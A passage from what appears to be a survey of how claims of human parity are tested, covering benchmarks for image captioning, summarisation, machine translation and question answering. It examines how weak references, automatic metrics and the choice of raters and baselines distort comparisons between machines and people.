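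| Machine: "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street." | 139.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Machine: the same sentence with "spraying" for "spewing" | 205.2 | 5 | 3 |

Both machine captions are accurate, but neither mentions the rainbow. The human caption mentions it and has the lowest CIDEr score of the three. Changing "spewing" to "spraying" adds 66 points without giving the reader any new information.

The systems did worst on unusual pictures. In one, a man stands next to a clothed dummy, and all four systems described two men. In another, a tennis player is celebrating, and all four wrote only that a man was holding a racket on a court. The systems described what such pictures usually show, which is also a good way to match a typical reference.

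The main weakness of THumB is that the raters were four of the paper's authors. They had written the rubric, partly by studying 50 of the 500 photographs. The captions weren't labelled as human or machine, but the human ones contained more mistakes in English and more unusual details, so the raters may often have guessed which were human.

The reported agreement between the two raters is also probably higher than it would have been if they had worked independently. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, but the second rater started from the first rater's scores and changed them where necessary.

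The human captions led on both precision and recall, so the result doesn't depend on giving the two equal weight. Their lead of 0.31 points is many times the margin of error, although it is smaller than the 0.37 points by which VinVL-large beat Up-Down. The lead is also only an average, as human captions had the best precision and recall, alone or tied, for 327 photographs and the worst for 65.

### CapArena

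Four years later, a larger test gave a different result. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared human descriptions of photographs with those of 14 models that accept both images and text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between October 2024 and February 2025, more than ten graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors, made 6,522 judgements of anonymous pairs of descriptions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair.

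Cheng and colleagues first had raters score each description from 1 to 5, but the raters agreed poorly because nearly every description covered the main content of the picture. In the final version, raters chose the better of two descriptions or declared a tie. They were told to judge accuracy and informativeness, to penalize strictly any mention of objects that were not in the picture, and to ignore style. If two descriptions were similar in quality, raters were to mark down one that was noticeably too long.

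A statistical model turned these judgements into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a contestant with rating $r_i$ beats one with rating $r_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

GPT-4o came first with a rating of 1171, and people came second with 1142. That gap implies that GPT-4o should win about 54% of its comparisons with people, but it won 49%. Its higher rating came from beating weaker models more often than people did.

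| Opponent | Rating | Comparisons with people | Won by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1171 | 83 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1141 | 61 | 55% |
| InternVL2-26B | 1139 | 76 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1130 | 82 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1105 | 60 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 638 | 68 | 99% |

None of the first five results differs reliably from an even split. Across all five, people won about 51% of the 362 comparisons. The paper concludes that the leading models "achieve or even surpass human performance". The data give good support for the claim that the models matched people, but don't show that any model was better.

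Several things had changed since THumB, including the models, which were far more capable. THumB's systems detected objects in a picture and then composed a sentence about them, whereas GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that can also hold a conversation or write code. Neither test included the other's systems, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models alone.

The task had changed too. COCO captions average about ten words, so the writer has to choose what matters most. Choosing well was people's main advantage in THumB. CapArena asked for detailed descriptions, often of a hundred words or more, which leave room for almost everything in the picture, but people tend to leave things out. GPT-4o mentioned the house and garden behind a puppy under a tree, and the posters in a window in a picture of a yacht at a dock, details that the human writers left out.

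The better test depends on what the caption is for. Berger and colleagues point out that a caption written for accessibility has to replace the picture, while a news caption usually adds to it. A long inventory suits accessibility captions better than news captions.

The human captions also came from different sources. Crowdworkers wrote COCO's, while CapArena took its from DOCCI, a dataset of new photographs with long, carefully written descriptions. These were probably harder for the models to match, so a weaker human baseline is unlikely to explain why the models caught up.

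Some of THumB's findings still held. Cheng and colleagues report that the models often failed on unusual scenes, missed small but important details and could not read the time on clocks. In one picture, a kitten leaps at a dog's face. An Alibaba model described the kitten as standing on its hind legs and reaching for a stick, and the rater preferred the human caption.

CapArena also shares some of THumB's weaknesses. Raters could sometimes have guessed the source from the style, since one model used bold headings and human writers made slips such as "it's belly". Two raters agreed on 81% of pairs when the models were far apart in the ranking, but on only 62% when they were close. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different views of which parts of a picture deserve emphasis.

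CIDEr was of no use for ranking models on these long descriptions. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the human votes with CIDEr scores, the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.28 with the raters' ranking. Preferring the longer description gave a correlation of 0.71, and METEOR gave 0.79.

More recent tests address human parity even less directly. For *RubiCap* (2026), expert annotators compared pairs of anonymous captions, some by models and some by expert writers. The writers counted objects more precisely, but some models named things the writers had not, such as the brand behind a logo or the exact model of a machine gun. The annotators liked one large model less because they found its nested bullet points hard to read.

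*VCap* (2026) compares captions of 500 images from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and uses no human captions. A judge model uses the five captions as references for one another and lists the facts that each one omits or gets wrong, and human annotators check the list. This is a demanding test of the models against each other, but it can't detect a fact that all five omit.

### Summaries that matched people on ROUGE

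Summarisation produced a result similar to the COCO one. From 2005 to 2007, the Document Understanding Conferences asked for summaries of up to 250 words that answered a question from 25 to 50 news articles. Ten assessors at NIST wrote four summaries per topic, and about 30 systems a year produced the rest. An assessor then read all the summaries for a topic, unlabelled and in random order, and rated each from 1 to 5 on *responsiveness*, meaning how much of its information helped to answer the question.

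*Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) compared these ratings with ROUGE scores, using jackknifing so that people weren't disadvantaged by having fewer references. Over the three years, the systems' ROUGE scores rose until the best were statistically level with people's, but every system was still significantly worse than people on responsiveness.

The gap was large. In 2007, assessors gave other people's summaries an average of 4.65. The systems averaged less than 3.

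In 2005, ROUGE's correlation with responsiveness was as high as 0.98, even with people and systems taken together. People were then ahead on both measures, so a metric that gave them higher scores seemed to work very well. Once systems caught up on ROUGE, its scores no longer separated them from people, although the assessors could still tell the two apart.

This was partly because systems often stopped mid-sentence when they reached the word limit. In 2007, the 15 systems that ended with a complete sentence averaged 2.79 for responsiveness, and the 17 that ended with a fragment averaged 2.46. Their ROUGE-2 scores, 0.098 and 0.092, did not differ significantly. A missing half-sentence removes few matching phrases, but it annoys a reader. Conroy and Dang also note that ROUGE handles generalisations badly. People often sum up several events in their own words, while most systems copied sentences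 from the articles.

The assessors were not entirely blind, because they had written some of the summaries themselves. In 2007 they gave their own summaries an average of 4.87, compared with 4.65 for other people's, and the gaps were similar in the other two years. They may have recognised their own work or liked summaries that made the points they would have made.

This bias can explain very little of the gap between people and systems. Only about a quarter of the human summaries an assessor rated were the assessor's own, so the bias raised the human average by less than 0.1 points. The difficulty of the task may have mattered more. The best system did as well as people in a different evaluation in 2006, where the task was easier and the judges had not written any of the summaries.

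### Summaries that people preferred to the references

All these tests used references that people had written for the purpose. Many datasets instead use text that someone wrote for another reason, which is much cheaper to collect. Raters often prefer a model's output to such a reference, but this may be more because the reference is poor than because the output is good.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The references were the short summaries that people had added to their own posts. The researchers first trained models to imitate these summaries. They then paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, and trained a second model to predict their choices. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to produce summaries that the second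 model rated highly.

Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the references. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of its comparisons with the references, and a model about five times as large won more often. But a model with about 13 billion parameters that had only learned to imitate the references won just 43%.

The preferred summaries were also longer, which could have explained the result. To check, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the labellers' choice from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. In outline,

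$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=s_A-s_B+\lambda\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure how much labellers like each source, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths, and $\lambda$ measures how much labellers favour length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. The larger model's win rate fell by about 5 points, to around 65%.

These labellers preferred the models trained on human feedback, yet those models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the models that imitated the references. When labellers compared two summaries from an imitating model, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Training had moved these models away from the references and towards summaries that labellers liked better, which lowered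 their ROUGE scores.

Reddit users add a summary for readers who can also see the post, but the labellers judged how well each summary would serve someone who could not see it. The models had also learned from thousands of such judgements. The 65% therefore doesn't measure how the models compare with people doing their best at the same task. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect a similar amount of high-quality human writing for comparison.

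Labellers also rated summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail, a widely used news dataset. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that appeared with the articles on the two news sites. These highlights averaged 5.54 out of 7, while *lead-3*, a method that copies the first three sentences of the article, averaged 6.23.

Lead-3 summaries are 50% longer, but they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. Such a result would usually be taken to mean that a program that only copies three sentences beat human performance.

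To check whether the labellers had made a mistake, Stiennon and colleagues looked through 143 comparisons and found 20 in which labellers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the highlights. In 13 of these, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editor expected readers to have seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article. The researchers agreed with the labellers and warned against treating the highlights as reference summaries.

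A similar problem affects captions collected from existing sources. For *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, annotators compared captions of 5,000 images and rated long captions by Google's Gemini and by InternVL3-8B above the ones that came with the images. This is a good reason to replace the original captions, but it doesn't show that the models describe pictures better than a careful writer.

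### Hiring better writers

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of human text matters, using CNN/DailyMail and XSum. XSum is a set of BBC articles from which the bold opening sentence is removed and used as the reference summary, so the reference often contains facts missing from the rest of the article. Crowdworkers judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful to the article.

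The researchers then hired six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, paying $4 per summary for 12 to 15 minutes' work. Crowdworkers rated a sample of these summaries on the same scales they had used for the references and for Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Relevance, 1 to 5 |
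|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |

The model's summaries score 0.67 points higher than the original references on coherence and 0.95 higher on relevance. Compared with the freelance writers' summaries, they score 0.13 points lower on coherence and only 0.14 higher on relevance. Both comparisons use the same model summaries, so most of the model's apparent lead over people came from the poor quality of the references.

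Weak references also distorted the comparison between systems. On CNN/DailyMail, older models trained on the dataset's references scored higher on ROUGE-L than Instruct Davinci, although crowdworkers rated Instruct Davinci higher for coherence and relevance. On XSum, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the faithfulness ratings was −0.27, so systems rated more faithful tended to score lower on ROUGE-L. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the dataset's references with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became clearly positive.

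The references can even make a model's summaries less faithful. Instruct Davinci's XSum summaries were 97% faithful when it was given only an instruction, but 77% faithful when it was also given five XSum references as examples. Two older models trained on many thousands of such references scored only 57% and 58%, presumably because they had learned from the references to add facts that were not in the article.

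For a more direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 pairs of summaries to six judges, who did not know which summary in each pair came from the model. The writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0. To get the lengths this close, the researchers had to ask the model for 25 words, because it regularly went over the limit.

Overall, the judges liked the two kinds of summary equally well. They also found the two about equally informative, choosing the human summary 51.1% of the time when asked which contained more facts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the human writers to fit more information into the same space by rephrasing.

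But the model copied much more heavily than the writers did. Its copied runs averaged about 12 words, while theirs averaged about 2. The judges also disagreed about which summaries they preferred. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, close to chance, compared with 0.32 for the question about facts. Some judges consistently preferred the model's summaries and others the writers'. One judge, who had written summaries for the study with little copying, still preferred the model's 57% of the time. The overall result was evenly split because the judges' opposite preferences cancelled out, not because they couldn't tell the summaries apart.

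## Blind human judgements of translations

Translation researchers have defined human parity more exactly than people in other fields have, and several teams have re-tested the best-known claims.

### Microsoft's definition and test

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity in two ways. Under the first, a machine achieves parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the second, it achieves parity on a test set if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores people give its translations and those they give the human ones.

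Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft adopted the second definition. They stressed that parity in this sense doesn't mean the machine is better than people or free of errors, or that it would do as well on other languages and subjects. They also ruled out BLEU and similar metrics as "nearly useless" for judging translations near human quality.

The researchers used the Chinese side of a set of 2,001 news sentences from WMT's 2017 contest. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without knowing where the translation came from. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in some deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to mark them down. To allow for strict and lenient workers, they converted each score into the number of standard deviations above or below that worker's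 average.

| Translation | Average score | Standardised score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Human, correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| Human, WMT's own reference | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft Translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
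| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

Translations in the same group do not differ significantly. Microsoft's system shares the top group with the human translation made from scratch, so it meets the definition.

However, the three human translations of the same sentences are in three different groups. Microsoft's system tied with the best of them and beat the other two. Sogou's older system tied with WMT's reference, so by the same definition it had already reached parity with that translation.

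### No difference found, or no difference

The second definition also has an awkward property. The fewer ratings a team collects, the easier it is for a machine to achieve parity.

Standardised scores have a standard deviation of about 1. If each translation gets $n$ independent ratings, the difference between two averages is significant only if, roughly,

$$\left|\bar z_{\text{machine}}-\bar z_{\text{human}}\right|>1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

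The scores in the table combine three rounds of rating, with at least 1,827 ratings for each translation, so a difference of about 0.065 is enough to be statistically significant. A single round had about 609 ratings, which raises the threshold to 0.11. Microsoft's best system led the corrected Google output by 0.096, which is between the two thresholds. The difference was significant in the combined data but not in two of the three rounds. A team that had run only one of those two rounds would have declared parity between translations that differ in quality.

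To show that two translations are equally good, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) note in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect such evidence, although parity is defined only as the absence of a significant difference.

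In Microsoft's data, the system led the human translation from scratch by 0.017, give or take 0.065, so the true difference on this measure is probably less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That margin is a little too narrow, because the ratings probably cover only about 200 sentences, each rated nine times. But further rounds on three other samples gave the same result. A shortage of ratings was therefore not the claim's main weakness, and the critics concentrated on what the workers had been rating.

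### Chinese that had started as English

About half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English. WMT's organisers had collected news stories in both languages and had each story translated into the other language. For the stories originally in English, Microsoft's system and its human translators were both turning a Chinese translation back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that text originally written in Chinese had about 13% more distinct words than the same amount of text translated from English. They suspected that the simpler sentences had favoured the machine.

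To check, they asked five bilingual people to rank three translations of 503 sentences: Microsoft's human translation from scratch, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. Two were professional translators and three were researchers in language processing. All five worked through each article in order and could see the sentences before and after the current one. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores, which are comparable only within a row of this table.

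| Sentences | Raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All five | 1.59 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Originally English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese | Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese | Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the ratings that Microsoft had collected from crowd workers. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on the sentences originally written in Chinese, and the lead was significant when they analysed those sentences alone. The lead disappeared on the other half, which had not originally been written in Chinese. This is the most damaging result for the original claim, because it comes from the same raters, rating scale and presentation.

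The human translations were not very good either. One headline, originally written in English, was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). It was translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professional translators preferred the output of Microsoft's system, "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had produced the human versions, or that someone had lightly corrected machine output, although Microsoft had instructed its translators to work from scratch. A more careful translator would presumably have widened the human lead on the Chinese half.

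### Single sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's crowd workers rated sentences in random order. The system also translated each sentence separately, whereas a human translator reads the whole article. Läubli and colleagues suspected that rating sentences in isolation hides the mistakes caused by translating them that way.

Eight professional translators, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, compared the human translation made from scratch with the output of Microsoft's best system. All the articles were originally written in Chinese. The raters chose the better translation or declared a tie, both for single sentences and for entire articles of about eight sentences each. Half of the raters could see the Chinese and judged which version expressed its meaning better. The other half saw only the two translations and judged which was better English.

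| Judged on | Shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.24 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| English | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| English | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

Professional translators judging the meaning of single sentences did no better than Microsoft's crowd workers at telling human translations from machine ones. Hiring experts and showing the translations side by side was therefore not enough to overturn the original result. When the translators judged the meaning of whole articles, they preferred the human version in 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties, up from 46% for single sentences. For the quality of the English, that share rose from 62% to 69%, but the increase could be chance.

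The result for single sentences rests on 189 decided comparisons, so the true human share could be anywhere from about 38% to 53%. That range includes a small human lead, so the apparent conflict with the human lead that Toral and colleagues found in Microsoft's ratings of originally Chinese text may not be real.

In one article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one of these sentences may find nothing wrong with the name, but a reader of the whole article could easily think it is about three apps.

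Läubli and colleagues were surprised that human translators' lead over machines was larger in the quality of the English than in accuracy of meaning, because fluency was supposed to be the strength of such systems. They suggest that the raters who could read the Chinese, most of them native Chinese speakers, were more tolerant of English that followed Chinese structure. That would fit the 2002 BLEU experiment, in which native English speakers rated one human translator's work above another's and native Chinese speakers saw no difference.

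### Who does the rating

In the test by Toral and colleagues, the two professional translators separated the human translation from Microsoft's more clearly than the researchers did. They also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.254, compared with 0.130 for the researchers. Toral and colleagues point to an earlier project covering eleven languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

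Five people are too few to isolate the effect of training. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, but one of the two professionals was a native English speaker, so first language may explain some of the difference. Agreement was low even among professionals. In the experiment with whole articles, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.32.

A larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), had professional translators mark individual errors by type and severity. They examined ten of the best entries, including human references, from WMT's 2020 contest for English to German and Chinese to English. The crowd's ratings had mixed human and machine translations in the ranking, but the professionals' error marks put the human translations clearly ahead.

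Single scores are imprecise by comparison. For Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The top three rows of Microsoft's table are less than 2 points apart. Averaging removes much of this noise, but it can't correct for errors that most raters missed. Some automatic metrics now agree with experts better than many human raters do.

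### The claims of 2019

WMT's contests also produced claims of parity. In 2018 its raters scored one English-to-Czech system significantly higher than the human translation, in a test with the same weaknesses as Microsoft's. In 2019 the organisers began using only text originally written in the source language and showing sentences in their original order, though still one at a time. About two thirds of the ratings came from crowd workers and the rest from translation researchers.

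A Facebook system scored significantly higher than the human translation from English to German and about the same from English to Russian. From German to English, several systems tied with the human translation.

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested all three results with eight translators and six other bilingual people, who compared translations of about 300 sentences per direction side by side. They had the neighbouring sentences on screen and the full source article in a separate file. The table gives the share of judgements, excluding ties, that favoured the human translation. An asterisk marks a significant preference either way.

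| Direction | Human translation | Result at WMT 2019 | Translators | Other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | The only one | Machine better | 51% | 46% |
| English to Russian | The only one | Tie | 55%* | 56%* |
| German to English | WMT's reference | Not tested | 48% | 27%* |
| German to English | A second translation | Tie | 60%* | 22%* |

For translation into German, the evidence supports a tie between the machine and people, but not the claim that the machine was better. For Russian, people were ahead. Translators and non-translators gave almost the same answer for Russian, so a judge's training as a translator does not always matter. The striking figures for non-translators from German to English come from one person, whose choices had little in common with those of the two translators.

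Most raters could easily see the context but did not use all of it. The translators said they rarely opened the full article, and they used it even less than the non-translators did. The re-test therefore shows little about how much whole articles matter.

### When the raters see a reference

For German to English, the outcome depends on which human translation the machine translation is compared with, because of how WMT ran the test.

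For the other two directions, the raters compared each translation with the source text, so they had to know both languages. For German to English, they compared each translation with an English reference, so WMT could use raters who knew no German. Because the reference was the standard for scoring, the human translation they scored was a second translation of the same articles. It got scores similar to the machine's, which was the evidence for parity.

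The machine translation was closer to the reference than the second human translation was. Toral measured the overlap with BLEU, and the machine translation scored 35.9 while the human translation scored 21.9. If raters give higher marks to wording that looks like the reference, the human translator was at a disadvantage.

When Toral showed translators both human translations without marking either as correct, they preferred the one that wasn't the reference in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. WMT's raters may therefore have marked down the better translation for differing from the worse one. This would be the same fault that the experiment with reworded German references found in BLEU.

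The evidence for this is indirect. Toral cites research that found such a bias in human raters and research that did not. The one non-translator in the re-test, who also had no reference marked as correct, ranked the machine translation first, then the reference, then the second human translation. A simpler explanation, then, is that if WMT's raters had similar tastes, they would have undervalued the second translation whatever they compared it with.

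### The contests since 2023

As systems improved, weak references became more noticeable. In 2023, WMT's organisers found that their Chinese-to-English reference was worse than most of the machine translations. They also suspected that their references for Hebrew and English were corrected machine output, even though they had paid for professional translations.

In 2024, raters marked the errors in a translation and then gave it an overall score. Human references were in the winning group in 7 of the 11 language pairs, though they may have tied with systems in some of those pairs. In the other four, at least one system did significantly better than the human reference.

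Poor references explain some of these losses. The organisers knew the English-to-Hindi reference was below standard but reported no such problem for the other three pairs. They described the best systems' English-to-Spanish translations as close to flawless, which would leave even an excellent translator little room to do better.

Human translators did less well in the 2024 experiment with Gemini's translations, where the machine's output scored better than the human references on error marking in all six language pairs. Four years earlier, human translations had scored clearly better under a similar method. The systems had changed since then, and the references may also have been worse.

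The 2025 contest gave systems whole documents without dividing them into sentences. Kocmi and colleagues released a preliminary automatic ranking in August, before the official ranking by human raters.

For 2026, WMT (2026) decided not to publish an automatic ranking in advance and to stop using automatic scores to exclude weak systems from human evaluation. It also planned to have raters compare translations directly. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a way to evaluate several translations at once.

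The same plans make it harder to compare machines with people. They encourage the translators who write the references to start from machine output, and many language pairs have no human reference at all. Where there are references, WMT describes them as corrected machine translations or as *pseudo-references*, which software selects from the available translations. A corrected translation is partly a machine's work, so a system that beats it may or may not be better than a translator working alone.

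It is unclear whether starting from machine output makes a reference easier or harder to beat. In Microsoft's 2018 test, the corrected Google output scored lower than the translation from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that seems to score corrected machine output higher. One explanation in the paper is that the judge rewards polish. Another is that it penalises the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch, which would be a bias like BLEU's.

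### Do the critics keep moving the standard?

Defenders of parity claims can object that the standard rises whenever a machine meets it. Researchers accepted crowd workers' ratings of single sentences until a system tied with people, and critics then wanted professional raters and whole articles. If researchers keep changing the test until people win, no system can ever achieve parity.

Researchers who assume that human translation is better may blame the method, or the reference, when a machine really has overtaken people. Läubli and colleagues openly assumed that professional human translation was still better, and designed their experiment to see whether a different kind of test would reveal it. In 2024, WMT's organisers took the success of the human references as a sign that their rating method worked well.

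But most of the changes have good reasons that do not depend on who wins. People read articles, not shuffled sentences, and turning translated Chinese back into English is a poor test of translating Chinese. WMT's 2024 method also sorted entries into 37% more groups than the older method, so it was better at telling translations apart in general.

Stricter tests have not always favoured human translators. In Toral's test, the machine did as well as the human translator from English to German, and Gemini later did better than human references when evaluators marked errors. Many systems now translate whole documents, so they can also take context into account.

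The case for using professional raters is weaker. Most people who use machine translation are not translators, and Toral asks whether it should count as parity if they notice no difference between machine and human translations. For a restaurant menu, it probably should. But many users cannot read the source text, so they would not notice when a fluent sentence says the wrong thing. In a contract or a medical leaflet, that kind of error matters more than how well the sentence reads.

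It is also unclear which human translator a machine should have to match. In chess, Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, and the rules determined the winner. Translators have no official ranking, and the two German-to-English translations show that whether a machine achieves parity can depend on which professional it is compared with. Toral suspects that even the remaining tie, from English to German, may be due only to a human translation that was not as good as it could have been.

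## Audits of human baselines in question answering and language understanding

In question answering and language understanding, researchers usually compare a system with a group of people, not a single translator. The result therefore depends heavily on how they combine the group's answers into one *human baseline*, the published figure for human performance. Leaderboards list this figure as another row, and few readers check where it came from.

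### SQuAD's human scores

The human score on SQuAD 1.1 comes from crowdworkers who earned $9 an hour. They marked the shortest piece of text that answered each question, at a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answer against the others', so people lost points whenever workers marked different amounts of text.

How many points people lost depended on the type of answer. On the development set, human F1 was 95.4 for names of people and 93.9 for dates, but only 82.4 for verb phrases, where it is less clear which words belong to the answer. People probably understood the verb phrases just as well.

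Other researchers have measured human performance on the same benchmark differently. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took the majority answer of three crowdworkers. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, answered about 1,000 questions themselves, after each had practised on 500 training questions and compared their answers with the references.

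| Human answers | F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Measured for *NewsQA* by a different method | 80.7 |
| One crowdworker, first release, test set | 86.8 |
| One crowdworker, version 1.1, test set | 91.2 |
| Majority of three crowdworkers | 92.6 |
| Researchers who had practised | 95.1 |

These figures come from different samples of questions, so the small differences mean little, but the full range is more than 14 points. By 2020 the best system had an F1 of 95.38, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). That was well above the score of one crowdworker but only 0.3 points above that of the practised researchers. The same report wrongly describes the human baseline as coming from multiple-choice questions.

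In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) changed how the human score was calculated for SQuAD 2.0. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and scored the majority answer, which usually scores higher than one person's. They noted that the SQuAD 1.1 method, which scored one worker's answer, had probably underestimated human performance. A system therefore had to outscore the majority answer of several workers to beat the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

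The new version was much harder for systems but not for people. One strong system's exact match fell from 78.6 to 63.4, while the human score rose from 82.3 to 86.9. The majority vote may explain part of the rise. Another likely reason is that about half of the new test questions have no answer in the paragraph, and people cannot lose points for wording when the right response is to abstain.

### One annotator or twenty

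Natural Questions, a Google dataset, has human scores of both kinds. It pairs questions that people typed into Google's search engine with Wikipedia pages. A system has to find the passage that answers the question, called the long answer, and if possible a short answer within it. It can also mark the page as having no answer.

Five annotators do the same for each test question. If at least two of them find a long answer, the system must give one that matches any of theirs. If fewer than two do, it must abstain.

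This rule puts individual annotators at a disadvantage. Suppose half of all annotators think a paragraph answers the question and half think nothing on the page does. At least two of the five annotators will choose the paragraph 81% of the time. A system that always chooses it is therefore right 81% of the time, while a person who chooses it half the time is right only 50% of the time.

To estimate human performance, the dataset's creators collected 25 annotations for each of about 140 questions. For each question, they kept five as references and combined the other twenty into a "super-annotator", which gives no answer if fewer than eight of the twenty contain one, and otherwise gives the most common answer.

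| | Long answer, precision | Long answer, recall | Long answer, F1 | Short answer, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.7 |

A system with an F1 of 80 on long answers would count as superhuman against the top row but fall well short of human performance against the bottom row. Google's page for the dataset gives only the super-annotator's scores, labels them a "human upper bound", and then refers to the progress needed to match "human performance". The super-annotator's scores are the better guide to how much systems can still improve, while the single annotator's score is more relevant to deciding whether a system could replace one annotator.

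Neither score measures correctness directly. Four experts reviewed a sample of the annotations and judged 10% of the long answers and 16% of the short ones wrong, and about another third of each debatable. Correct answers also varied a lot. When asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 25 annotators gave 11 different correct short answers.

### SuperGLUE's mixture of methods

The human average on SuperGLUE combines eight scores that several teams obtained in different ways. Declerck and colleagues traced each team's method. The last column gives the best score among the five leading systems in 2023.

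| Task | Test items people answered | Human answer | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 100 of 3,245 | majority of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB (what a speaker believes) | 100 of 250 | majority of five | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 of 500 | majority of five | $23.75 | 100 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC (several sentences needed) | 166 of 166 | majority of four | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
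| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 10,000 of 10,000 | one worker | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning) | 300 of 1,400 | average of individuals | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 146 of 146 | majority of five | $23.75 | 100 | 98.6 |

Declerck and colleagues object most prominently that people and systems mostly answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, people answered only 3% of the test set. Their score of 89 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance. Small samples make people's leads uncertain too. Someone who answers all 100 COPA questions correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy of 97%, which is lower than the best system's score.

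The overall average has the same problem. If we treat the questions that people answered as random samples, the human average of 89.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. DeBERTa, the first system to pass that average, scored 0.5 points higher, a margin of about one standard error.

Declerck and colleagues are only partly right that these benchmarks limit people's scores while helping systems. A small random sample is as likely to be easy as hard, and some of the methods helped people. Most of the human answers, for example, are majority votes. If five people were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. Real mistakes often coincide, so the gain is usually smaller, but the WiC baseline would probably have been higher with a majority vote.

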